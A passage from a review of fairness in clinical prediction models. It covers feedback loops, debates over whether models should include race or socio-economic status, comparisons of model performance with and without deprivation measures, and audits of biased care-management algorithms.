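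Treatment can create a similar loop. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts 0%, and the hospital cannot discover that newer ECMO machines might have saved some of them.

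Paulus and Kent see a danger of this kind for underserved patients in intensive care. Hospitals that give worse or less aggressive care have more deaths, so a model trained on data from many hospitals may predict a higher risk of death for the kinds of patients those hospitals treat. Doctors who rely on the model may then withdraw care from these patients earlier.

The usual checks can miss this harm. Suppose the hospital in the transplant case once had enough organs for everyone, then began to reserve them for patients with the best predicted survival. In the poorer group, 250 more people would die, yet the model's AUC would rise from 0.58 to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the groups would be larger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC cannot fall in such a situation if the treatment helps everyone, doctors previously treated all patients alike, and the model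 divides patients into two groups.

Retraining a model can also undo its benefit. If doctors treat the poorer group in the extra-risk case and prevent half of the illness, the group's recorded risk falls from 12% to 6%. A model retrained on those records would predict 6% for both groups, doctors would stop treating the poorer group, and its risk would return to 12%. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. Some loss of calibration may therefore be a good sign.

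Balcarcel and colleagues recommend predicting what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment, such as the risk of illness if the patient takes no drugs. Ideally, the data for this come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, researchers must assume that they have measured everything that affects both who gets treatment and how patients fare. This assumption is hard to defend for poorer patients, because their access to care affects both and seldom appears in the records.

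### The argument for using every predictive variable

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) prove that using an additional predictive variable never makes patients worse off on average, and makes them better off on average if it changes the best treatment for some of them. They write about race, but the proof applies to any variable, including income.

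Suppose a doctor knows a patient's age and blood pressure but not their income. The doctor has to choose one treatment for everyone with the same age and blood pressure, so the best choice is the one with the best average result. A doctor who also knows patients' incomes can choose a treatment for each income group separately. Choosing the same treatment for all of them is still possible, so the result cannot be worse. If *U*(*a*, *z*) is the expected result of treatment *a* for income group *z*, then:

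average over *z* of [max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *z*)] ≥ max over *a* of [average over *z* of *U*(*a*, *z*)]

The overall gain equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average gain. In the extra-risk case, half of the patients get a different treatment and each gains 0.022, which gives the net benefit of 0.011 calculated above.

The proof depends on assumptions that fail in the other two cases. Manski and colleagues assume that the outcome in the data is the patient's true state of health and explicitly exclude proxies, so the proof does not cover under-recorded illness. They also assume that one patient's treatment does not affect another's, which is false when organs are scarce. Finally, they assume that doctors know the true risks and choose what is best for each patient.

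In a 2021 article, Manski argues that prediction requires only a statistical association, so race can be used even if it is a social category and not a biological one, and nobody has shown that it causes the illness. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer to predict the disease without knowing whether it works because relatives share genes or because they live in similar surroundings. Manski also argues that people who would leave out race should explain why the benefit to society outweighs the harm to patients' care.

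Some objections to using race in medicine apply less to SES. In The EDU Ledger's *A new paper defends the use of race in medicine*, a critic named Jones argues that the practice encourages people to think that race is real. Income and education are real, so using them doesn't encourage a false belief in the same way. Briggs, whom Manski and colleagues quote, objects that race stands in for many other causes, which are often socio-economic, but this is, if anything, an argument for measuring SES directly.

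The better reply to Manski and colleagues is that their model takes poor access to care as given. They describe a man with type 1 diabetes whose insurance will not pay for the newest kind of insulin. The doctor is right to prescribe an older kind, because the patient can afford it and is more likely to keep taking it. In their model, society should deal with the causes of such disadvantages earlier, and the doctor should do the best for the patient as things stand. That is good advice for one doctor with one patient, but a prediction model used for thousands of patients is closer to a policy, and if it treats poor access to care as fixed, it can help keep that access poor. Manski and colleagues do leave room for the doctor to campaign for wider access to new treatments outside the consultation, or to help with the patient's social needs in preparation for later care.

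The gain from an extra variable may also be small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that most people get the same screening recommendation with or without race in the model, and that the rest gain little from the change. This is because extra variables mostly change decisions for patients near the treatment threshold, where the choice matters least. With a threshold of 10%, for example, the net benefit of treating a patient is 0.022 if their risk is 12%, but 0.006 if it is 10.5%.

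Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied a calculator that estimates the chance of a urinary infection in young children with a fever. Its developers had replaced race with previous infections and the length of the fever. The new version recommended a urine test by catheter for 27 of 112 Black children for whom the old one had not, and dropped the recommendation for 7. The shares of infections it detected in Black and other children became more equal, but expected outcomes for patients hardly changed. The study covered only about 290 children, so it could have missed a small effect.

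### When knowing the group adds information

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when group membership improves predictions. Group membership adds nothing if patients with the same other inputs have the same risk whatever their group. Otherwise, a model that uses it should predict better. In their simulations, such a model was better calibrated within each group and had a higher net benefit. Sensitivity (the share of ill people a model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) did not both improve, and often one rose as the other fell.

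Whether SES improves a model's predictions depends partly on whether the other inputs are causes or effects of the illness. High blood pressure causes strokes. If a given blood pressure is equally dangerous for rich and poor, and nothing else affects their risk differently, a model that includes blood pressure gains nothing from SES, even if poorer people have higher blood pressure on average. A test result is an effect of the disease, and a positive one is more likely to be right where the disease is more common, so knowing the group helps even if the test works equally well in every group. In the earlier example of one test used in two groups, a positive result was right half the time in the group with less disease and 63% of the time in the other.

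Pfohl and colleagues also found that group membership adds nothing if the other inputs already identify the group almost perfectly. A small gain from adding SES can therefore mean either that SES does not matter or that the model can already infer it from variables such as past visits.

This analysis assumes that the data are accurate and represent the patients for whom doctors will use the model. That assumption fails in the under-recorded case, where the records show different risks in the two groups although the true risks are equal. A developer who followed the analysis would therefore include SES.

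### The argument against predicting by group

Paulus and Kent point out that nobody can measure an individual's risk the way a nurse measures blood pressure. A model estimates it from what happened to similar people, so the estimate depends on which characteristics are used to define similarity. They see an overlap with prejudice, which also judges people by their group. In the extra-risk case, 880 of the 1,000 poorer patients will never fall ill, but the model gives all 1,000 the same high risk. In the transplant case, a poorer patient whose family can provide excellent care at home gets the same low rank as one who lives alone. If the data also reflect worse care in the past, the feedback described above can make the group's disadvantage permanent.

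Paulus and Kent favour including race in a model that helps a doctor and patient decide together whether a drug is worthwhile, if race has an important effect that other variables do not capture. They object to using race to ration care. They compare this to a bank using race to predict who will repay a loan, which they consider unethical even if it makes the predictions more accurate. One approach they describe for rationing is to use only well-established causes of the outcome and leave out possible stand-ins for race, such as ZIP code. This would also exclude area deprivation scores.

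One reply is that a prediction that leaves out SES is no more individual, because it compares the patient with a larger group of rich and poor people together. Another is that rationing often gives priority to people at high risk, in which case leaving out a group's extra risk moves its members down the list. Ladin and colleagues, whose panel included Paulus and Kent, illustrate this with more than a million Americans with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but below the level for diabetes). Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. If a prevention programme took the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would make up 51% of them if the model included race and 31% if it did not.

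The panel concluded that models should include race only where leaving it out would harm people of colour. It also called for more routine use of the social conditions, including SES, that race may stand in for. The diabetes example assumes that diagnoses are equally complete in both groups, and the panel asks developers to check for label bias before they trust a difference between groups.

Paulus and Kent also describe rationing care by changing who qualifies, for example by using different thresholds for different groups, without restricting the model's inputs. In the lung cancer study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues estimated how using a different threshold for the most deprived fifth of areas would affect benefit when there were only enough scans for 3% of people. Across the best available choices of thresholds, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 units per 10,000 people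 in that fifth, while the benefit to the whole population varied by only 0.8 per 10,000. Shifting scans towards deprived areas therefore reduced the overall benefit only slightly. The figures could be different in a national screening programme because UK Biobank volunteers are less deprived than the British population.

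## Comparisons of models with and without socio-economic variables

One way to judge whether a model should include socio-economic status (SES) is to fit it to past records with and without SES, then compare the two versions on other patients. In studies of models that already used long medical records, adding SES barely improved predictions. In heart-risk scores, which use only a few measurements, leaving out SES made risk estimates for the poorest patients almost a third too low.

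### Long records, little gain

The largest comparison covers 2,951,588 adults in Kaiser Permanente's Northern California system, which both insures and treats its members. In *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, Schuler, O’Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020) predicted seven outcomes over one year: death, high cost, and heavy use of five kinds of care, from office visits to emergency admissions. Their basic model had 123 inputs, mostly diagnoses. They then added 27 variables describing each patient's neighbourhood, including its housing, jobs, crime and access to food. With a neural network, the best of their three methods, the AUC for death stayed at 0.94 after this addition, the AUC for high cost fell from 0.85 to 0.84, and the other five AUCs did not change.

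Schuler and colleagues also tried adding 18 clinical variables, such as body mass index, long-term blood sugar and a score built from 14 laboratory tests. These barely improved the predictions either. Blood sugar clearly matters to health, so the comparison mainly measures how much of this information the 123 basic inputs already contained.

Kaiser's members all have insurance, whereas Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, studied a more mixed population. Their patients were residents of Durham County, North Carolina, who used Duke University's health system or a public clinic for underserved patients. They fitted models to 90,097 patients and tested them on 122,812. The models predicted eight outcomes over three years, including heart attacks, strokes, asthma admissions and emergency visits. A neighbourhood socio-economic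 score alone predicted these outcomes weakly, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.63. The largest increase in AUC from adding the score to 41 variables from the medical record was 0.008, for accidents.

In Sicily, as already described, adding deprivation to a score of past illnesses left the score's AUC unchanged. Rea and colleagues also found that the score's AUC fell slightly across four classes of deprivation, from 0.78 in the least deprived to 0.76 in the most deprived. Adding deprivation as a single extra term could not remove this difference, because it changes the score of everyone in a class by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

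In *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked 42,665 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to statistics about their counties and predicted death in hospital, death within a year, and readmission within 30 days. Adding the county data did not improve the AUC for any of the three outcomes. There was also no gain in a check on 13,324 patients from hospitals across the United States. However, the data were coarse. Massachusetts has only 14 counties, so patients from rich and poor districts of the same county received the same values.

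| Data | Outcome | AUC without added SES | AUC with added SES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, 2,951,588 adults | Death within a year | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Duke, 122,812 test patients | Heart attack within three years | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| Duke, the same patients | Emergency visit within three years | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Sicily, 1,062,221 adults | Death within a year | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Boston intensive care | Readmission within 30 days | 0.67 | 0.67 |

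None of the four teams reported calibration separately for the poorest patients. Yang and colleagues reported it for all patients together, and it sometimes improved. For death in hospital, adding one set of county data cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 11 percentage points to 3, but the model then identified fewer of the patients who died. For readmission, the gap shrank from 39 points to 35. Only 6% of patients were readmitted within 30 days, so neither version of the model gave useful estimates of readmission risk.

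Yang and colleagues conclude that SES data can make models fairer for particular groups, but their evidence for this is thin. For Black patients with diabetes, they compared calibration with and without SES data 27 times. Adding the data significantly improved calibration twice and significantly worsened it three times. For older patients with diabetes, it significantly improved calibration three times and never significantly worsened it. With so many comparisons, one or two significant results would turn up by chance.

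### Why a full record absorbs most of the effect

A medical record could make SES redundant by identifying poorer patients or by listing the illnesses through which poverty shortens their lives. The Duke data favour the second explanation. Bhavsar and colleagues found that all 41 variables together explained 31.2% of the variation in neighbourhood SES, while age, sex, race and insurance alone explained 28.7%, so diagnoses, tests and visits added very little information about the kind of area a patient lived in. Rea and colleagues also give the second explanation for their result in Sicily.

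The same figures show that Duke's model "without SES" still included insurance, which is a measure of SES. Bhavsar and colleagues were therefore testing whether information about a patient's neighbourhood improves a model that already includes insurance. Both American models also relied on path-dependent variables. Duke's used the number of times a patient had each laboratory test instead of the results, and Kaiser's assigned a healthy blood sugar value to patients who had not been tested. A developer who drops SES because of these studies still has a model that depends on past access to care.

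How much SES improves predictions should also depend on how complete the health record is. Suppose 10% of richer people and 30% of poorer people have kidney disease, and it raises the risk of dying within five years from 2% to 10% in both groups. Poorer people then die more often (4.4% against 2.8%), but adding income to a model that already includes kidney disease would not improve its predictions.

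Now suppose that doctors have diagnosed the disease in every richer patient who has it, but in only half of the poorer patients who do. Among people with no recorded diagnosis, the risk of death is 2% for the richer group and 3.4% for the poorer group. Income now helps predict death because it indicates illness missing from the record. The model can use income this way only if deaths are recorded equally well in both groups.

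### What an unchanged AUC can hide

Schuler and colleagues argue that if neighbourhood data helped any part of Kaiser's population, the overall results would have shown a small gain. That gain could be very small. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are poor, and clinical measurements place 80% of each group at low risk and 20% at high risk. The true risks in the low-risk and high-risk categories are 4% and 16% for the richer patients, and 6% and 24% for the poorer ones.

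When poorer patients' risk is 50% higher than that of other patients, a model without socio-economic status (SES) predicts 4.2% for everyone at low risk and 16.8% for everyone at high risk, which underestimates poorer patients' risk by 30%. Adding SES corrects this error completely but raises the AUC only from 0.66 to 0.67. If poorer patients' risk were 20% higher, the model without SES would underestimate it by 15%, and adding SES would raise the AUC by about 0.005.

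Schuler and colleagues report AUCs to two decimal places, which could hide a gain of that size. But their other measures of fit did not improve either, so an error as large as 30% in a tenth of Kaiser's members seems unlikely. Comparing predicted with observed risk in the poorest neighbourhoods would test for such an error directly.

### Longer horizons and patients without insurance

Schuler and colleagues expect neighbourhood data to be more useful over periods longer than a year, and they cite a study in which such data improved predictions of long-term death after a heart attack. This is reasonable because most people who die or enter hospital within a year are already ill, and a full record lists their illnesses. Over ten years, many of those who fall ill are healthy at the start, so their records are less informative, and their living conditions have longer to harm them. Bhavsar and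 colleagues looked for the effect at Duke over periods from 30 days to three years and did not find it, but three years may be too short.

Duke's data also include people without insurance. In the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods, 14.6% of patients paid for their own care, compared with 3.3% in the richest quarter. Patients from the poorest quarter averaged six times as many emergency visits a year (0.97 against 0.16) but almost the same number of outpatient visits (6.6 against 6.3). This suggests that some of the poorer patients went without routine care. If so, their records would be less complete, and adding SES to a model should improve its predictions more.

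Bhavsar and colleagues did not publish separate results for people who paid for their own care. These people made up 7.8% of the patients used for fitting, so they had little influence on the overall AUC. Everyone in the study had seen a doctor or visited a hospital in the previous year. Nearly half of uninsured American adults had no such contact in a recent year, and none of these four studies can show how well a model would work for them.

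### Heart-risk scores in Scotland

Heart-risk scores use far fewer inputs and usually look ten years ahead. *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* compared ten such scores or families of scores. Only two, New Zealand's PREDICT and Britain's QRISK, include both deprivation and ethnicity. Scotland's ASSIGN includes deprivation but not ethnicity, the American Pooled Cohort Equations, which came before PREVENT, include ethnicity but not deprivation, and the other six include neither.

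*Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues, 2022) tested ASSIGN, the Pooled Cohort Equations and SCORE2, a European score that does not include deprivation, on 15,506 Scottish adults. The participants joined the study between 2006 and 2011 without cardiovascular disease, and the researchers followed them through hospital and death records until 2021. All three scores performed badly in their original form. ASSIGN, which was fitted to data from the 1980s, predicted about twice the observed risk. The researchers therefore adjusted each score to the average risk in the study before comparing areas.

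| Score | Includes deprivation | Most deprived areas: predicted | Most deprived areas: observed | Least deprived areas: predicted | Least deprived areas: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIGN | Yes | 8.39% | 9.13% | 6.45% | 6.21% |
| SCORE2 | No | 4.63% | 6.43% | 4.72% | 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | No | 4.66% | 6.69% | 4.85% | 4.22% |

The observed figures differ between rows because each score counts a different set of events. SCORE2 and the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted a slightly lower average risk for the most deprived group than for the least deprived, partly because the most deprived group was younger. Its observed risk was about 60% higher. ASSIGN's remaining errors were small enough that they could be due to chance.

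Errors of this size can change who gets treatment. If the Pooled Cohort Equations are wrong by the same proportion at every level of risk, a prediction of 7.5% means a true risk of about 10.8% in the most deprived areas and 6.5% in the least deprived. The older American guideline used a predicted risk of 7.5% as its threshold for offering a statin, so a patient in one of the most deprived areas with a true risk of 10% would have had a predicted risk too low to be offered one.

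ASSIGN counts more kinds of heart disease than the other two scores and also uses family history, so deprivation may not explain all of its advantage. Kimenai and colleagues therefore refitted all three scores to the Scottish data with deprivation as an additional input. Adding deprivation significantly improved all three scores' predictions for men, but they report no such result for women. In the refitted ASSIGN, a man's rate of cardiovascular disease was about 15% higher for each ten points on the Scottish deprivation index, so a man in an area scoring 38 would have about one and a half times the rate of a man with the same other risk factors in an area scoring 8.

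Part of that extra risk may come from worse treatment. Kimenai and colleagues note that poorer people are less likely to receive the drugs that guidelines recommend, so they would have more heart attacks than their initial blood pressure and cholesterol would predict. A score that includes deprivation would then direct more preventive treatment to the people who had been missing it.

ASSIGN has changed since that test. According to *Tailoring cardiovascular risk prediction to females*, the developers fitted ASSIGN 2 to combined data from the same Scottish study and UK Biobank (44,947 people in total). The newer data should correct the old version's overestimates, but the Scottish study would no longer be an independent test of ASSIGN 2.

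### How QRISK and PREVENT use deprivation now

QRISK, the score that UK guidance recommends, has included deprivation since its first version in 2007. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility*, report that QRISK2 added ethnicity a year later and that QRISK3 kept both. QRISK measures deprivation with the Townsend score, which combines an area's levels of unemployment, overcrowding, home ownership and car ownership. *Optimal risk assessment intervals for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, published in 2025, still lists the Townsend score among the QRISK inputs.

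The AUC changes little when any variable is added to these models. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* introduces QR4, the newest model in the family, which was developed with data on nearly 10 million adults. It adds seven risk factors for both sexes, including lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and two more for women. In a separate 6.8 million people, the AUC rose from 0.831 to 0.835 for women and from 0.812 to 0.814 for men. Few doctors would conclude from this that lung cancer is unimportant, and a gain of 0.004 from adding deprivation would not show that deprivation is unimportant either.

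PREVENT's deprivation index is still optional, so a doctor who enters a ZIP code and one who does not can get different estimates for the same patient. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, report that when PREVENT's developers added the index, the AUC hardly improved and calibration stayed about the same. Whole-population results like these can conceal a large error in a small group, as the invented example above shows.

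Downie and colleagues instead tested individual SES in 1,998 Black and white adults from Baltimore, about 39% of whom had incomes below 125% of the federal poverty line. Poverty, low education and not owning a home were each associated with more deaths from cardiovascular disease, but none of these associations was significant after adjustment for PREVENT's risk estimate. Unemployment remained significant, and unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at about 3.4 times the rate of employed people with the same predicted risk. Adding unemployment to PREVENT raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79, but this could have been chance, since only 53 people in that analysis died of cardiovascular disease.

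About half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health. Unemployment may therefore have been a proxy for illness that PREVENT does not measure, which would make it a useful predictor but a doubtful measure of poverty. The study also excluded 1,496 people with missing data, who were somewhat poorer and more likely to die of cardiovascular disease than those included. Downie and colleagues could not test calibration because they had data only on deaths, and PREVENT also predicts non-fatal events.

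Wright and colleagues calculated both American scores for 50,123 primary care patients in Tennessee to estimate how switching to PREVENT would affect treatment. They used the deprivation index for 99.6% of the patients. Among the 36,430 who were not taking statins, the number above the 7.5% threshold fell from 9,541 with the Pooled Cohort Equations to 2,079 with PREVENT. Lowering PREVENT's threshold to 3% produced 32.7% more statin recommendations for white patients than the Pooled Cohort Equations had at 7.5%, but 4.7% fewer for Black patients.

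The 2026 American guideline now uses the lower threshold and advises doctors to consider a statin from a risk of 3%. PREVENT's developers removed race and offered the deprivation index partly to capture the conditions behind racial disparities, but Wright and colleagues found that the index made up for only part of the drop in Black patients' eligibility. Their study has no data on who later fell ill, so it cannot show whether PREVENT's lower estimates for Black patients are too low or the old ones were too high.

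### Net benefit in UK Biobank

In the lung cancer study, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that including deprivation in the model made no meaningful difference to net benefit within subgroups. The model selected 4.8% of people for a scan both with and without deprivation.

Smoking is a likely reason deprivation added so little. In the Scottish study, 30.1% of people in the most deprived areas smoked, compared with 8.5% in the least deprived. A lung cancer model that includes how much someone smokes already contains much of the information that deprivation could provide.

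A second UK Biobank model had a different result. It predicted type 2 diabetes over five years in 477,558 people so that doctors could refer those at high risk to a diet and exercise programme. Without ethnicity as an input, the model underestimated risk in Asian and Black people. At a referral threshold of 15%, Asian participants gained about 23 units of subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people from the version without ethnicity and 55 from the version with it. White participants gained little from either version.

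### Leaving race out of cancer models

Race differs from SES, but more researchers have published calibration by racial group, and their results show what the missing figures for poorer patients might look like. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* describes a model that helps doctors decide how often to screen a woman. With race included, the predicted number of advanced cancers among Black women matched the observed number. Without race, the prediction was 39% too low. Removing race also reduced the share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had classed as intermediate or high risk, from 75.3% to 47.5%.

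Leaving race out of a model can make its predictions worse for some minority patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models that predicted whether bowel cancer would return within three years of surgery in 4,230 patients. The AUC was 0.75 with and without race. Leaving race out worsened calibration for Black patients. At a 5% risk threshold, the model without race missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 10.0% among Asian patients, compared with 9.2% and 1.6% for the model with race.

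Yet at that threshold, the model without race had a higher net benefit for Black and white patients, and a slightly higher one overall, despite its worse calibration. For Black patients, including race reduced missed recurrences only from 8.3% to 7.0%, but raised the share of recurrence-free patients flagged from 65.0% to 74.9%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only 554 Black patients, about one in seven of whom had a recurrence.

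The study closest to the problem of SES is *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024), which examined family history of bowel cancer in 77,836 adults, most of whom had joined through community health centres in the south-eastern United States. Black participants had more bowel cancer than white participants, but fewer reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more did not know. Among white participants, a family history raised the odds of bowel cancer within ten years by about 74%. Among Black participants it made no difference, probably because those who left the answer blank often did have a family history.

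A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it rates too many Black patients who report none as low-risk. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson let the weight differ by race, which improved calibration in both groups. The AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but the share of Black participants in the half of the population with the highest predicted risk, who would get priority, rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

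Patients with little access to care may also know little about their relatives' diagnoses, so a developer could test the same approach with SES by adding income to the model and letting the weight of family history or a past diagnosis vary with income. However, the racial difference in this study remained after the researchers adjusted for education, household income and insurance.

### The label that both models share

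All of these comparisons evaluate both versions of a model against the same recorded outcome. They therefore cannot detect label bias in that outcome, which can make the worse version look better, as in the hypothetical example of under-recorded illness.

How much illness a model misses in people who do not get care depends on the outcome it predicts. Six of Kaiser's seven outcomes measure the use of care or its cost, and all eight of Duke's require the patient to visit a clinic or hospital. Someone who has a mild heart attack and stays at home counts as healthy in the models both with and without socio-economic variables. Khor and colleagues identified cancer recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment, so a patient who dropped out of follow-up could appear to be free of cancer.

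The mortality results from Kaiser and Sicily are more reliable than the results for visits and spending, because deaths are less likely to go unrecorded. The Baltimore study also used deaths, but it relied on the recorded cause of death, which may be less accurate for people whom no doctor knew well.

In Scotland, accounting for missing records would probably strengthen the case for including deprivation. If people in deprived areas were less likely to reach hospital with a heart attack or stroke, their true risk was higher than the observed 6.43%, and SCORE2 underestimated it by more than the table shows. Missing records could also explain why a study finds no gain from SES, as in the earlier example of diabetes in two districts.

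Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson reduced the problem by combining cancer diagnoses from follow-up surveys, state cancer registries and death records. They also repeated the analysis with other definitions of the outcome, and family history still predicted cancer better for white participants. A cancer that no doctor found before the patient died of something else would still be missing from all three sources.

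## Audits of models used in hospitals and health plans

An audit can sometimes reveal label bias that comparing two models on the same records cannot. Researchers check the predictions of a model that a hospital or insurer uses, or plans to use, against other facts about the patients, such as blood test results that the developers never used. They can also examine how staff act on a prediction, because those actions may cause harm even when the prediction is accurate.

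### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one such product in use at a large academic hospital. PBS identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum, in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

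The algorithm used data from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. Race was not an input. The algorithm was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information about the patient and asked them to consider enrolment.

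Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same gap, so it did not depend only on which diagnoses doctors had recorded. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier studies link differences of that size to death rates about 8% higher for blood pressure and 30% higher for HbA1c.

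The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so on average a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The fault came from using spending as the label, and the algorithm was already in use when Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem.

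Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two other causes. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and race can affect care directly, through discrimination or patients' distrust of doctors. They did not estimate how much each cause contributes, so the audit is only partly evidence about SES. Black patients also had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis.

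### How much a better label helps

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, which aren't known when a model selects patients. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, but new software probably won't reach it.

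A second test gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, without using race, and tested them on patients they had held back. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all spending | Their share of avoidable spending | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
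|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. The patients selected by predicted illness account for less total spending than those selected by predicted spending, but for almost as much avoidable spending (18.2% against 18.7%). Avoidable spending matters more to a hospital that wants to control its costs, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies. Selecting patients by any of the three labels assumes that those with the greatest needs gain the most from the programme, which the audit did not test.

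Doctors had a say in who joined, but they seem to have done little, if anything, to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from among those with the same scores, a difference that could be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Repairs since 2019

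After the audit, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on past data, and the team hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

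New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Government Technology reported that Optum replied that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care, which it said often have socio-economic causes. The enrolment figures weaken that defence because they show that doctors who saw the scores did little to close the gap.

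When a developer has no better label than spending, removing an input can improve predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* for models in which the input has a linear effect. Removing the input helps if, among patients who are alike in every other input, it rises with the label but does not rise with the true outcome. It also helps if the input falls as the label rises but does not fall as the true outcome rises.

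The earlier invented case of under-recorded illness meets this condition, because SES was related to recorded illness but not to true illness. With SES, the model predicts risks of 18% and 12% when the true risk is 20%, a root-mean-square error of 5.8 percentage points. Without SES, it predicts 15% for everyone, an error of 5 points. The extra-risk case does not meet the condition, because poverty there went with more of both recorded and true illness.

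Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict spending, using synthetic data, modelled on real patients, that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. Among equally ill people, high past spending partly reflects easy access to care, so it predicts future spending better than future illness.

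To use this result, a developer has to know how each input relates to the true outcome, which is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome in a small sample, which may be enough. In the 2025 study *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels in the table above.

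Some developers keep the same label but change how much each patient's record counts in training, a method called reweighing. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review, describes a study of postpartum depression among people on Medicaid. In that study, reweighing narrowed the gap between Black and white patients' risk scores more than removing race from the model did, but neither method identifies women whose depression no doctor diagnosed.

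### A care programme that predicts hospital visits

UC Davis Health in California built its own care management model with a different label from Optum's. The model estimates a patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more, a cut-off that matches the number of people they have time to contact, and decide with each patient's doctor whom to call. Staff from the population health, information technology and equity teams spent two years on the project (UC Davis Health, 2025).

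Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, audited the model on 114,311 patients' records from 2020 to 2022. They grouped patients by the Healthy Places Index, a California score of neighbourhood living conditions in which a low value means poor conditions. The table gives the results for hospital stays. The share of each group that the model flagged can be calculated from the other figures.

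| | Quarter with the worst conditions | Quarter with the best conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an unplanned hospital stay | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients the model flagged | 12% | 4.5% |
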